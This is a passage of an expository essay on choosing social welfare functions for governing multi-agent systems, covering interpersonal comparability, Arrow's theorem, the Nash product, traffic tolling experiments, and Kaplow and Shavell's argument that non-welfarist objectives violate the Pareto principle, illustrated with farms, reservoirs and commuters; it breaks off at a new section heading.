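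The prioritarian sum favours the worse off without giving the worst-off absolute priority. A common choice is *g*(*u*) = *u*^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or the logarithm of *u* when ρ is 1. With ρ = 0 this is the plain sum. With ρ = 1 it ranks states as the product does, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As ρ grows, the ranking approaches leximin. For the farms, *s*1 is best when ρ is below about 0.6, *s*2 from there to about 3.5, and *s*3 above that. Anyone who wants a governance to maximise welfare therefore has to decide how much extra weight, possibly none, to give the badly off.

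*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2011) gives an example with two indivisible items and three agents. Agent 2 values the pair at 17 but the single items at only 4 and 2. The sum is highest when agent 2 gets both items. Since there are fewer items than agents, someone always gets nothing, so the minimum and the product are 0 for every allocation. Leximin still selects an allocation, giving one item to agent 1, who values it at 5, and the other to agent 3, who values it at 6.

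A more cautious test is whether one state is better than another on several of these views at once. One state Lorenz-dominates another if the worst-off agent has at least as much in it, the two worst-off together have at least as much, and so on up to the whole group, with strictly more in at least one of these comparisons. Both *s*2 and *s*3 dominate *s*4, but none of *s*1, *s*2 and *s*3 dominates another, so the test does not settle the farms' actual dispute.

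### What the governance can compare

*Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers should choose a function based on which comparisons between agents they can justify. The mathematics comes from work by Sen, Roberts, d'Aspremont and Gevers. If a governance has no grounds for preferring one way of writing an agent's utilities to another, it should rank the states the same way under both.

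| What the governance can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Permitted function |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | The same increasing function applied to everyone's utility | Minimum |
| Gains only | *u*ᵢ becomes *a*·*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ | Weighted sum |
| Neither | *u*ᵢ becomes *a*ᵢ·*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ | Product of gains over a benchmark, once one axiom is weakened |
| Levels and gains | *u*ᵢ becomes *a*·*u*ᵢ + *b* | Mean utility, adjusted for how far agents are from the mean |

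The multipliers *a* and *a*ᵢ are positive. Without a subscript, *a* means that all agents share a unit, and *b* means that they share a zero point.

The farm example shows what goes wrong when a function relies on a comparison that the governance can't make. If we multiply farm C's utilities by 4, they become 4, 12, 16 and 12 in the four states. The sums are then 23, 26, 25 and 19, and the minimums are 4, 6, 4 and 3, so *s*2 now ranks first on both. The product is four times as large in every state, so *s*2 still ranks first on that too. The next table adds two other changes.

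| | Original utilities | Farm C's × 4 | Farm C's + 4 | Logarithm of everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | *s*1 | *s*2 | *s*1 | *s*2 |
| **Product** | *s*2 | *s*2 | *s*1 | *s*2 |
| **Minimum** | *s*3 | *s*2 | *s*2 | *s*3 |

Only the product is safe if the governance doesn't know farm C's unit, and only the sum is safe if it doesn't know farm C's zero point. If it knows only who is better off than whom, it can rely on the minimum. (The product survives logarithms here, but exponentials would move it to *s*1.)

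The maximum would pass the same test as the minimum, since applying one increasing function to everyone's welfare doesn't change who is best off either. Shilov and colleagues mention in a footnote that the result for levels needs an additional "mild" equity condition. The ethical case for the minimum depends mostly on that condition, because it makes the governance prioritize the worst-off agent instead of the best-off one.

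When the governance can compare both levels and gains, it can use mixtures such as (1 − γ) times the mean plus γ times the minimum, with γ between 0 and 1. For the farms, this mixture favours *s*1 if γ is below 1/3, *s*2 if γ is between 1/3 and 4/7, and *s*3 if γ is above 4/7. The sum and the minimum are also permitted. Better information about the agents widens the choice of function, but someone still has to set γ on moral grounds.

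### Arrow's theorem and the benchmark

These results assume that the governance can produce a complete and transitive ranking whatever the agents' utilities are. They also assume the weak Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and continuity. Independence means that the ranking of two states depends only on the agents' utilities in those two states. Continuity means that tiny changes in utility do not reverse a strict ranking. An optional further assumption, anonymity, requires the governance to treat agents the same regardless of who they are, which makes all the weights equal.

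*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what independence prevents. Two agents face costs of 2 and 4 in state *x*, 4 and 2 in *y*, and 3 and 3 in *z*. If a governance divides each agent's costs by the gap between that agent's highest and lowest cost, *x* and *y* tie. If the costs in *z* change to 1 and 8, *x* wins, although the costs in *x* and *y* are the same as before. An agent could exploit this by misreporting its cost in a state that nobody expects the governance to choose.

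In 1951 Arrow assumed that a governance has only each agent's ranking of the states, which is less information than any row of the table allows. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts, he held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". He proved that with at least three states, any rule that satisfies the weak Pareto principle and independence for all possible preferences makes one agent a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

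Majority voting avoids dictatorship, but it can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose farm A ranks three states *x*, *y*, *z*, farm B ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and farm C ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three farms prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*, so each state loses to another.

Measuring the size of each agent's own gains does not help if the governance can't compare them between agents. Farm A has 12 in *s*1 and 8 in *s*2. We can turn this pair into any other pair in the same order, such as 1,000 and 1, by changing the unit and the zero point. Under independence, the governance may use only those two numbers, so the only usable information is that farm A prefers *s*1, and Arrow's problem returns. Shilov and colleagues report that no rule satisfies their axioms at this level of comparison. Strictly speaking, a dictatorship does satisfy them, and excluding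 it requires anonymity or Arrow's explicit condition against dictators.

We can avoid this problem by letting the ranking also depend on a benchmark state that no agent prefers to the available options. If farm A has 0 in the benchmark, its gain over the benchmark is 1.5 times as large in *s*1 as in *s*2, whatever the unit and zero point. The governance can multiply such ratios across agents without knowing how the agents' units compare. With independence weakened in this way, the axioms lead to the product of gains over the benchmark, possibly with exponents that give some agents more weight.

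But the choice of benchmark can decide the result. If the benchmark is 0 for every farm, *s*2 has the largest product. If *s*4 is the status quo and the governance measures gains from there, *s*1 is excluded because farm C would lose. In *s*2 farm C gains nothing, so the product is 0. In *s*3 each farm gains 1, so the product is 1 and *s*3 wins. The governance therefore has to justify the farms' starting points, even though it avoids comparing the farms.

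*Principal-Agent Problem with Third Party* (2023) calls the product a compromise between the sum and the minimum, because it rises with total utility and with transfers that reduce inequality. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) objects that describing a trade-off between fairness and efficiency already assumes interpersonal comparison, and instead says that the product encodes both at once. This is more careful, but the fairness it describes is limited, because a governance that cannot compare the farms cannot identify farm C as the poorest.

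### Water, roads and solar power

Shilov and colleagues apply their method to irrigation. Farms differ in soil, crops and rainfall, so they argue that a regulator can't compare what water is worth to each, which favours using the product. They drop anonymity because farmers hold different water rights, and use each farm's rights *c*ᵢ as its exponent. Farm *i*'s benefit from an amount *x*ᵢ, compared with having no water, is *q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *q*ᵢ is its benefit per unit. Maximising the product of the terms (*q*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)^*c*ᵢ gives each farm a share of the water equal to its share of the rights. With 60 units of water and rights of 3, 2 and 1, the farms get 30, 20 and 10.

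The productivity figures *q*ᵢ drop out because they multiply the product by the same number whatever the allocation, so the regulator doesn't need to know them. A regulator who did know them and maximised the plain sum of benefits would give all the water to the farm with the highest *q*ᵢ. Many places already allocate water in proportion to rights, and the derivation shows one set of assumptions that supports the practice. It cannot show that the rights are fair, because it takes them as given when it uses them as the exponents that determine each farm's share.

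In their second application, 40 long-distance commuters drive through a junction where 40 short-distance commuters join them. Everyone then takes either a fast or a slow link to the same destination. If only gains are comparable, the governance minimises total delay, and it doesn't matter who gets the fast link. If levels are comparable too, it can add a penalty for the longest total delay, which favours the long-distance commuters because they have already spent time on the road. If nothing is comparable, it maximises the product of the commuters' time savings relative to uncontrolled traffic, and everyone uses the fast link half the time.

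Shilov and colleagues give a reason for each assumption. Delays can be treated as comparable because everyone has 24 hours in a day, or as not comparable because some people accept a long commute to live in a larger house. The second reason concerns responsibility more than measurement. Commuters' minutes are just as easy to compare whether they wanted a garden or couldn't afford to live closer, but only those who wanted a garden seem to have accepted the delay in exchange for something. They also acknowledge that a community may settle the level of comparison politically.

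The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the choice of formula. Hall and colleagues compare three rules for deciding whose solar power to refuse when the grid is full: minimise the total amount refused, minimise the largest individual amount refused, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts accepted. Suppose a household offers 2 kilowatts, a farm offers 10, and the line can carry 8. Any split that fills the line minimises the total refused. Minimising the largest refusal means that each gives up 2 kilowatts, so the household can't export anything. The logarithmic rule accepts all 2 kilowatts from the household and 6 from the farm. Maximising the smallest amount accepted would also protect the household, so prioritising the worst-off can lead to opposite decisions depending on whether the worst-off participant is the one with the most power refused or the least accepted.

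The level of comparison also limits what a governance can claim about its success. The farms' total utility is 20 in *s*1 and 10 in *s*4, but if zero points are arbitrary, *s*1 cannot be called twice as good, because adding 4 to farm C's utilities changes the totals to 24 and 14. The most one can say is that moving from *s*3 to *s*2 adds 4/3 as much to the total as moving from *s*2 to *s*1.

Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, find a similar problem in the price of anarchy, the standard measure of how much a system loses when nobody governs it. It is the best achievable welfare divided by welfare in the worst equilibrium. In their two-player example, the best sum of payoffs is 6 and the equilibrium sum is 4, so the ratio is 1.5. Tripling one player's payoffs changes neither player's behaviour, but the ratio rises to 1.625 and a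 different outcome has the highest sum. If welfare is measured as the product of payoffs, the ratio stays at 2.25. A designer who cites the price of anarchy to justify intervention should first explain why the agents' payoffs are in comparable units.

### The separateness of persons

Rawls's objection to the sum stands even if the governance can compare the farms perfectly. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person, and so fails to take the distinction between persons seriously. Someone who has a tooth out today to avoid months of pain is the one who benefits, but when the governance moves from *s*2 to *s*1, farm C loses and other farms benefit. Robert Nozick made the same complaint in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its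 own good, only different people with their own lives.

Utilitarians can answer that adding people's interests gives each person's gains and losses equal weight without merging the people. They can also point out that the rival functions impose uncompensated losses. Moving from *s*3 to *s*2 raises the product but leaves farm C worse off, and moving from *s*1 to *s*3 raises the minimum but takes a total of 10 units from farms A and B. Derek Parfit added that if the unity of a single life is a matter of degree, the boundary between lives may matter less than Rawls assumed.

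Ordinary policy gives utilitarians some support. Alastair Norcross points out that we accept speed limits high enough to cause some extra deaths because they save many people a little time. Anyone who holds that small benefits to many can never outweigh a grave loss to one has to explain why those limits are permissible. One explanation is that each driver gains from faster roads and runs only a small risk, so the policy may be in everyone's interest before anyone knows who will be killed. This explanation works for speed limits but not for farm C, whose loss is known in advance.

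The objection thus seems strongest as a demand that those governing the system justify their choice to each agent separately. It does not single out a welfare function. Rawls took it to support priority for the worst-off, while Nozick concluded that people have rights that no total of welfare can override.

John Taurek pressed the point furthest, in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). A supply of a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin. Each of the six stands to lose one life, he argued, and nobody suffers the loss of five. Suppose that being saved is worth 1 and dying 0, and that the governance saves the five with probability *p*. The functions then give these results when we apply them to the six people's chances:

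- The sum, 5*p* + (1 − *p*), is highest at *p* = 1, so the governance saves the five.
- The minimum, which is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, is highest at *p* = 1/2, which is Taurek's coin.
- The product, *p*⁵(1 − *p*), is highest at *p* = 5/6, a lottery in which each person's chance reflects the size of the group.

If we apply the functions to the final outcomes instead, the minimum and the product are 0 either way, while the sum and leximin favour the five.

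A common reply to Taurek starts with one person on each side, where a coin toss seems right. If a second person joins one side and we still toss a coin, it looks as if that person's life made no difference. A follower of Taurek can say that it did, because the newcomer now has a half chance of rescue too. Many people think the newcomer's life should count for more than that. Another argument relies on Harsanyi's kind of ignorance. If the six don't yet know who will be in which position, saving the five gives each of them a 5/6 chance of survival, while tossing a coin gives each only 1/2. This is a strong reason for an ambulance service that faces many such cases among strangers to count numbers. It is weaker where the same people are always in the minority, such as patients with a rare disease.

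In *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, Thoma (2021) shows that the choice between chances and outcomes also arises for large populations. One policy gives each of ten million people an additional 0.002% risk of losing 30 well-being-adjusted years of life. Another gives each of a thousand people a 10% risk of the same loss. The first will harm about 200 people and the second about 100, yet Thoma sees an intuitive case for the first because it spreads the risk. Governance that gives extra weight to the badly off can favor the first policy only if it applies the weights to people's prospects rather than to how their lives turn out.

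### Welfare as a design decision

According to Endriss and colleagues, research on multi-agent systems usually takes the sum for granted, while welfare economists compare it with alternatives. They propose that designers choose a function to suit each application, an approach they call welfare engineering. When several owners have jointly paid for an observation satellite, each should get a fair share of its time, so they recommend maximizing the welfare of the worst-off agent. In online commerce, where the agents have few commitments to one another, they recommend the sum. They say the maximum can suit a designer who sends out several programs with the same goal and cares only that one of them succeeds.

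A theorem supports using the sum for commerce. If agents can pay each other, a deal can benefit everyone involved exactly when it raises the sum of utilities, because the winners can then compensate the losers and still come out ahead. For example, suppose agent 1 holds two items that it values at 7 together and agent 2 values at 8. Agent 2 can buy them for 7.5, and both gain. Any sequence of such deals ends at the largest possible sum, provided the agents can find the deals and don't spoil them by bluffing. But the result depends on measuring utility in money, so a rich principal's agent can outbid a poor principal's agent for something the poor principal needs more, and the sale will still raise the sum.

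Endriss and colleagues write that ethical considerations dominate the choice of welfare function in human societies, but that for software agents the choice is a "technical design decision". Their claim about software agents is convincing for the programs that share a goal. These programs have one principal, and nobody is worse off when a particular program fails, so choosing the maximum is like choosing a search method.

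The satellite is different because its agents represent people. The claim that joint funders deserve fair shares is a moral one, and an owner who had paid 90% of the cost might dispute what counts as fair. The case for using the sum in commerce also rests on a moral assumption, that traders owe each other nothing beyond the deal. Each recommendation depends on an ethical premise in the description of the application. Calling the choice technical hides that premise from the people affected, who may never see the specification.

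Thoma raises the same concern about economists who advise governments. A recommendation based on a single measure can hide the contested moral judgements behind it and lend them the authority of science. She suggests either involving the public and elected officials in those judgements or presenting several measures side by side. In a simulated system, a designer can easily report the sum, the product and the minimum for every policy. Unlike taking the sum for granted, welfare engineering at least requires the designer to name a function, which critics can then challenge.

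### Oesterle's comparison of road closures and tolls

Oesterle gives the example of a junction where either a hundred cars wait five seconds each, or one car waits 500 seconds and the rest drive straight through. The total delay is the same, but the second arrangement seems unfair. In his traffic experiments on governance, he therefore measures fairness separately from average travel time, which stands for social welfare.

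They compare three regimes: no governance, road closures, and ∆-tolling, which raises the toll on a road as congestion slows its traffic. Simulated drivers take the quickest route or, when there are tolls, the route with the lowest combined travel time and toll. Each driver has a "value of money", the amount of travel time they consider equivalent to one unit of toll. Oesterle measures unfairness by the slope of the best-fit line relating travel time to this value. A slope of zero means that drivers who care more about money have neither longer nor shorter journeys on average.

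The first network is a random graph with 59 nodes. Over ten runs, closures and tolls both cut average travel time by about 3%. The slope of travel time against drivers' value of money was −0.01 without governance and 0.0 with closures, but 0.74 with tolls. At that slope, a driver with a value of money of 5 travels about 3.7 time units longer than a driver who doesn't mind paying, on journeys that average roughly 17. If people with little money mind tolls most, the poor bear the burden of reducing average travel time.

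The second set of networks extends Braess's paradox, with 21 demand patterns and five runs for each. Closures beat tolls by a few percentage points on travel time and again had slopes near zero. With tolls, the direction of the bias depended on network size. Drivers who cared most about money had longer journeys in small networks, while those who cared least had longer journeys in large ones. Tolls did worse partly because the road that needs closing in Braess's paradox never gets congested, so ∆-tolling never charges for it and has to put high tolls on the roads that lead to it.

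Tolling looks much less effective when Oesterle adds the tolls to the drivers' costs, but doing so assumes that the revenue does the drivers no good. If the governance returned the revenue to them, the tolls would be transfers within the group, like the payments in Endriss and colleagues' theorem, and would cancel out of a sum measured in money.

The design of the experiments also favours closures in some respects. Oesterle searched for a random network in which closing one road helps, though he did not select it based on how closures compared with tolls. In the Braess networks, he used closures already known to be best, and a governance that had to discover them might do worse.

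The fairness measure is also narrow, since it detects only differences related to the value of money. In one small network from the same chapter, closing a road shortens journeys when everyone makes one particular trip. When everyone makes a different trip, the same closure raises the average journey from 25 to 26, and closing a second road as well lowers it to 24. If both groups use the network, a governance that minimises total travel time will tend to choose the closures that suit the larger group. The smaller group may then have longer journeys every day, and the slope will still be zero if both groups care equally about money.

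## Any utility over system states, and its conflict with unanimous preference

Oesterle's governance utility can be any function *F* from system states to numbers, so unlike the sum, product or minimum of the agents' utilities, it could give weight to a full reservoir for its own sake. Kaplow and Shavell (2001) prove in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* that, under a few conditions, an objective that gives weight to anything besides the agents' utilities must sometimes rank a state above one that every agent prefers.

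### When an objective goes beyond welfare

If *F* is a social welfare function, then *F*(*s*) = *W*(*u*₁(*s*), …, *u*ₙ(*s*)), where *W* is a rule such as the sum. *F* goes beyond welfare exactly when it assigns different values to two states even though each agent's utility is the same in both. No *W* can reproduce such an *F*, because *W* would need two values for one list of utilities. If no two states are like this, we can define *W* of each list as the value *F* assigns to every state with that list.

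Suppose a water board adds a bonus for the water level to the farms' total:

*F*(*s*) = *u*_A(*s*) + *u*_B(*s*) + *u*_C(*s*) + level/10,

with the level in per cent. The first two states in this table have the same utilities but different scores, so the board's objective goes beyond welfare.

| State | Farms' utilities | Water level | Sum | Bonus | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 5, 4, 4 | 60% | 13 | 6 | **19** |
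| *y* | 5, 4, 4 | 30% | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| *y*⁺ | 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 30% | 14.5 | 3 | 17.5 |

### The proof, step by step

1. Since *F* goes beyond welfare, there are two states *x* and *y* in which every agent has the same utility, but *F*(*x*) > *F*(*y*). Here the scores are 19 and 16.
2. Take some good that every agent wants, and change *y* only by giving each agent a little more of it. Call the new state *y*⁺. For the farms, the good could be a cash rebate that raises each farm's utility by 0.5 and leaves the water at 30%.
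3. Every agent prefers *y*⁺ to *y*. Each agent is as well off in *x* as in *y*, so every agent also prefers *y*⁺ to *x*.
4. If *F* is continuous in the good, a small enough gift changes *F* by less than the gap between *x* and *y*. The gap is 3, and the rebate adds only 1.5.
5. So *F* still ranks *x* above *y*⁺, by 19 to 17.5, although every farm prefers *y*⁺. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

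Any rebate worth less than 1 unit to each farm has the same result. A rebate worth exactly 1 produces a tie, which the weak form also forbids. Reducing the bonus shrinks the conflict but doesn't remove it. With a bonus of level/1,000, the gap between *x* and *y* is 0.03, and the board goes against the farms' unanimous preference whenever each would gain less than 0.01.

In *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000), Kaplow and Shavell illustrate the argument with a legal example, corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims. Suppose wrongdoers do so under one regime, while under another they pay higher fines and social insurance covers the victims, leaving everyone exactly as well off. Someone who gives corrective justice any weight must rank the first regime higher. Now suppose the second regime saves a penny per person in administrative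 costs. If a penny is too little to change the ranking, that person favours a regime that is worse for everyone, including the victims.

They also give a simpler argument for cases in which everyone is in the same position. If three identical farms always receive identical treatment, any rule that lowers their total utility lowers each farm's utility by the same amount, so a board that accepts a lower total to keep the reservoir full makes every farm worse off. This argument works without assuming continuity. Simulated systems often consist of many copies of one program, so the case is less artificial there than in law. But the argument applies only if the copies also end up with equal outcomes, at least on average, as the ten drivers do when they take turns on the detour.

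### What the proof assumes

The second step needs a good that every agent wants and that the governance can increase for all of them at once. Among people, money usually qualifies, but some artificial systems have no such good. If two programs compete for a single contract and care about nothing else, whatever is better for one is worse for the other. They therefore never both prefer one state to another, so no objective can violate the weak Pareto principle.

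Adding a single agent can also prevent the conflict. Suppose a river trust joins the three farms as a fourth agent, and its utility is the water level divided by 10. The trust prefers *x* to *y*⁺, so the preference for *y*⁺ is no longer unanimous. *x* and *y* also no longer have the same list of utilities, and the board's *F* is now the plain sum of four utilities. The board scores every state as before, but its objective is now a welfare function because it counts one more agent. Whether *x* is worse for "everyone" therefore depends on which agents are counted. If a village downstream depends on the water, the theorem shows only that the board's objective can be bad for all the farms, which is a much weaker complaint.

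The proof also needs a rich set of states, which small systems may lack. In the original reservoir table, no two states have the same list of utilities, so the proof's first step fails. A conflict with unanimous preference can still arise there, because the water level is a function of the farms' utilities, as the earlier weighted sum showed, but not an increasing one. The board's own objective has the same problem, since it scores both *s*3 (13 + 6) and *s*4 (10 + 9) at 19, while the weak Pareto principle requires ranking *s*3 higher.

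With a bonus of level/20 instead, the scores for *s*1 to *s*4 are 21, 19, 16 and 14.5, and the board never goes against a unanimous preference. Some increasing function of the farms' utilities would give the same scores, so nobody could tell from the board's rankings of these states whether it values the water for its own sake. To find out, one would need to know how it ranks states that are not in the table, such as the fifth state with the utilities of *s*3 and a level of 90%.

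Larger systems can also avoid the conflict if their utilities are recorded coarsely. If the model records utilities only in whole units and the bonus is level/200, the bonus is never more than half a unit, so it can only break ties between equal totals. This objective depends on more than welfare, assigns every state a number and satisfies both forms of the Pareto principle.

If utilities can vary smoothly, no single number can represent this kind of tie-breaking. Suppose the water level breaks ties at every total, including among states in which the three farms have equal utilities. Among those states, the full reservoir must score higher than the low one at each total, leaving a gap between the two scores. All the farms prefer any such state with a higher total, so the gap for a higher total must lie entirely above the gap for a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, and no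 two gaps share one. But a continuous range contains more totals than there are fractions, so there can't be a separate gap for every total. A governance can still compare totals first and water levels second, but no *F* of Oesterle's kind can represent that ranking.

### One society or many

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment under the same title, accepted the theorem for a society with one fixed set of utility functions. But they pointed out that welfarism, as social choice theorists usually define it, also requires the rule *W* to be the same whatever utility functions people have. A governance could satisfy the Pareto principle in every society and still use different rules in different societies, for reasons unrelated to utility. Excluding this requires further assumptions, such as transitivity and independence.

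Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree in their reply, which has the same title, but call the point irrelevant to their purpose because the fairness principles they attack concern decisions within a society. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime would not be satisfied to hear that each country considers only its citizens' utilities and merely uses a different formula.

This is a fair answer about punishment, but the point matters more to someone designing a system of governance. Suppose two river basins each have three farms with the utilities in the reservoir table, and each basin's board maximises the product of utilities with the farms' water rights as exponents. In the first basin, farms A, B and C hold rights of 3, 2 and 1. The product is about 85,000 in *s*1 and 55,000 in *s*2, so the board chooses *s*1. In the second basin, the rights are 1, 2 and 3. The product is 588 in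 *s*1 and 7,776 in *s*2, so the board chooses *s*2. Neither board goes against a unanimous preference, since each product rises with every farm's utility. Yet the boards choose differently because the farms hold different rights, which are not facts about anyone's utility.

So the theorem excludes considerations that are weighed against the agents' utilities in the total, but not those that determine how much each agent's utility counts. Kaplow and Shavell themselves said in 2000 that they placed no formal limit on principles of distribution, so a principle could give more to Joe because he is tall. In a rejoinder, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), the legal scholar Howard Chang objects that a definition of welfarism broad enough to allow this has little content.

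### Chang's right to a fair outcome

Chang had already proposed a way to combine fairness with the Pareto principle, in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). He gives everyone a right to the outcome that is best by some criterion of fairness, but lets them waive it together if they all prefer another outcome. Almost any criterion can be used, and his own counts only what Dworkin called personal preferences.

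Suppose the criterion is the water level. *s*4 ranks highest, so each farm has a right to *s*4. All three farms prefer *s*3, so they waive the right and *s*3 moves to the top. They don't waive it for *s*1 or *s*2, because farm C would lose under *s*1 and gain nothing under *s*2. Those two states therefore stay below *s*4, with *s*2 ahead of *s*1 by water level. The final order is *s*3, *s*4, *s*2, *s*1, which is the water-level ranking with the first two states swapped, and the board chooses *s*3. If *s*1 and *s*4 exchanged water levels but kept their utilities, the board would choose *s*1, so its choice depends on more than utilities.

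Chang avoids the theorem by giving up continuity. In his view, a less fair state ranks above the fair one whenever everyone gains from it, even by a penny, no matter how unfair it is. Kaplow and Shavell think this makes fairness trivial, since the smallest gain shared by all can outweigh any amount of unfairness. If there were any limit on how much unfairness a given gain could outweigh, even a trillion to one, continuity would hold and so would their proof. Chang answers that fairness gives way only when everyone agrees. If even one person objects, no gain to the others can override that person's right. He also notes that leximin, a purely welfarist rule, violates continuity too.

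Chang's argument is stronger on this point. In the reservoir example, using the water level as a tie-breaker changes nothing because the four totals differ, but using it as a baseline moves the choice from *s*1 to *s*3. Even if unanimous agreement overrides fairness, fairness is far from trivial when the agents rarely agree.

His procedure has a more troubling feature, which three other states bring out.

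| State | Farm A | Farm B | Farm C | Water level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 6 | 6 | 2 | 50% |
| *q* | 7 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| *r* | 6 | 4 | 3 | 70% |

If only *p* and *q* are available, the farms disagree and the board chooses *p*, which has more water. If *r* becomes available too, every farm has a right to it because it has the highest level. All three farms prefer *q* to *r*, but farm C would not give up *r* for *p*, so the board now chooses *q*. Adding *r* has reversed the ranking of *p* and *q*, although the board does not choose *r*.

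Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd, because people could spend money to make an option feasible merely to change the decision. Farm C, which gets 4 in *q* and 2 in *p*, would have good reason to do so. Chang replies that what people will accept depends on what they could insist on. Most negotiations work this way. For example, a tenant with a long lease gets a better offer to leave than a tenant without one. But Chang's rule suits a negotiation better than an automatic governance. A governance that works by restriction changes the available states whenever it changes the permitted actions, so under this rule it might have to recalculate everyone's rights each time. It also couldn't give each state a fixed number in advance, because the right number would depend on which other states were available.

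### Mistaken and hostile preferences

The theorem is an objection to other objectives only if violating the Pareto principle is wrong. The usual reason for thinking it wrong is that a governance that ranks *x* above *y*⁺ cannot justify the choice to anyone. Farm C's loss of the rebate can't be justified by a benefit to farm A, because farm A loses too. Someone who holds that the reservoir matters in itself will answer that 30 points of water justify a loss of half a unit each. The theorem does not refute this, but it does show that anyone who gives the water independent weight must be ready to give that answer.

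The argument from justification also assumes that agents are better off in the states they prefer. Suppose all three farms prefer *y*⁺ because they expect a wet winter, while the board's forecasts point to a drought in which a reservoir at 30% would ruin them. Unlike the two farms that disagreed about where to find water, these farms all make the same mistake. If the board keeps the level at 60%, it goes against their unanimous preference but leaves them all better off. The natural first step is to show the farms the forecast and ask again. If they still prefer *y*⁺ once they know what the board knows, it is harder to call their preference a mistake, and the board would need another reason to override it.

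Hostile preferences raise a different difficulty. Chang describes an example from Sen in which a person gains at the expense of someone richer. In one state the government has redistributed some of the richer person's wealth, and in another it has let the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Sen stipulates that each person's utility is the same in both states, so a welfarist must rank them equally, but most people would not. Ranking redistribution higher is the first step of Kaplow and Shavell's proof. If both people then receive a small enough extra benefit in the state with the torture, both prefer that state, but those who ranked it lower would hardly change their minds. Harsanyi's proposal to leave malicious preferences out of the total has the same problem. A governance that follows it can rank two states differently even when every agent's full utility is the same in both,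 so it will sometimes reject what everyone wants.

Chang accepts the Pareto principle even here. He argues that cruel preferences should be ignored because nobody should have to suffer for their sake. If the victim really prefers the outcome, nobody is sacrificing anything against their will, and forbidding it would make people give up what they want although no one objects. This is persuasive when the victim has decent alternatives. It is much less persuasive when farm C, with a utility of 1 in *s*1, lets farm A's owner humiliate it in exchange for water, because farm C prefers the exchange only because its starting point is so bad. Chang's own theory can deal with this case, since applying it means first checking whether farm C had a right to something better than *s*1. The Pareto principle alone can't, because it ranks the two states regardless of how farm C came to face them. Sen went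 further and concluded that the principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, mainly because it conflicts with individual liberty.

### Ethical and technical welfarism

How much a breach of the Pareto principle matters thus depends on what the utilities measure. Baujard (2022), in *Ethics and technique in welfare economics*, distinguishes two kinds of welfarism. Ethical welfarism is the moral view that social welfare depends only on individual well-being, together with a defended account of what well-being is. Technical welfarism is the practice of calculating social welfare from the utilities measured in a real situation and no other information. Most cost–benefit analyses are technically welfarist and measure utility by people's willingness to pay.

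A governance can be welfarist in the ethical sense without being welfarist in the technical sense, and vice versa. Suppose a water board cares only about the farmers' well-being but can't measure it, so it aims for a high water level because full reservoirs have meant good harvests. Its ethics are welfarist, though its calculations contain no utilities. Kaplow and Shavell allow for this when they say that notions of fairness can be useful proxies for welfare. They add that people may have a taste for fair treatment, which then belongs in their utilities. A scheduler that adds up the rewards of programs P and Q is technically welfarist even if the numbers have nothing to do with anyone's well-being, so the technical form alone is no evidence of an ethical commitment to welfare.

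On what Baujard calls the standard view, the two kinds belong to different stages. Philosophers choose a theory of well-being, and technicians apply it without adding values of their own. She doubts that the stages are fully separate. Other defenders of welfarism accept that the technical measure differs from well-being but think it good enough as long as the two rise and fall together. When they don't, a policy can raise measured welfare while lowering people's well-being, and an evaluator who favors it by following a welfarist method violates the main principle of welfarism.

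Kaplow and Shavell's proof shows how general this problem is. Suppose each driver's well-being falls by 1 for every minute of travel and for every unit of noise, but a road authority records only the minutes.

| Route plan | Minutes | Noise | Each driver's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 20 | 4 | −24 |
| Second plan | 22 | 2 | −24 |
| Second plan, half a minute faster | 21.5 | 2 | **−23.5** |

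The first two plans are equally good for every driver, but the authority prefers the first because it is two minutes shorter. It also prefers the first to the improved second plan, even though the improved plan is better for every driver. According to its own records, the authority maximises only the drivers' utility. But if welfare means the drivers' well-being, its objective depends on something besides welfare, so the proof applies to it as it does to a bonus for the water level.

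An incomplete measure of welfare can therefore harm every agent, just as an objective that ignores welfare can. If every driver would choose the slower plan, the authority's records probably leave out something the drivers care about. A program that maximises recorded travel time savings cannot detect this omission unless its designers also let the drivers report which plan they prefer.

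## Objectives other than welfare and what each assumes

A road authority that records only travel times may still aim to serve its drivers, but many authorities deliberately aim at something other than welfare. Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2020), in *Revisiting the history of welfare economics*, argue that economists whose theories rested on individual welfare alone regularly brought in other values when they gave practical advice, such as equality as a good in itself, respect for people's rights, or concern for how an outcome came about. This history suggests that people making practical decisions often find welfare too narrow, though it doesn't prove the economists right, since they may have been inconsistent.

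Every objective discussed below fits Oesterle's definition of a governance utility, but they differ in what someone must believe to think a governance should pursue them.

### The owner's interest

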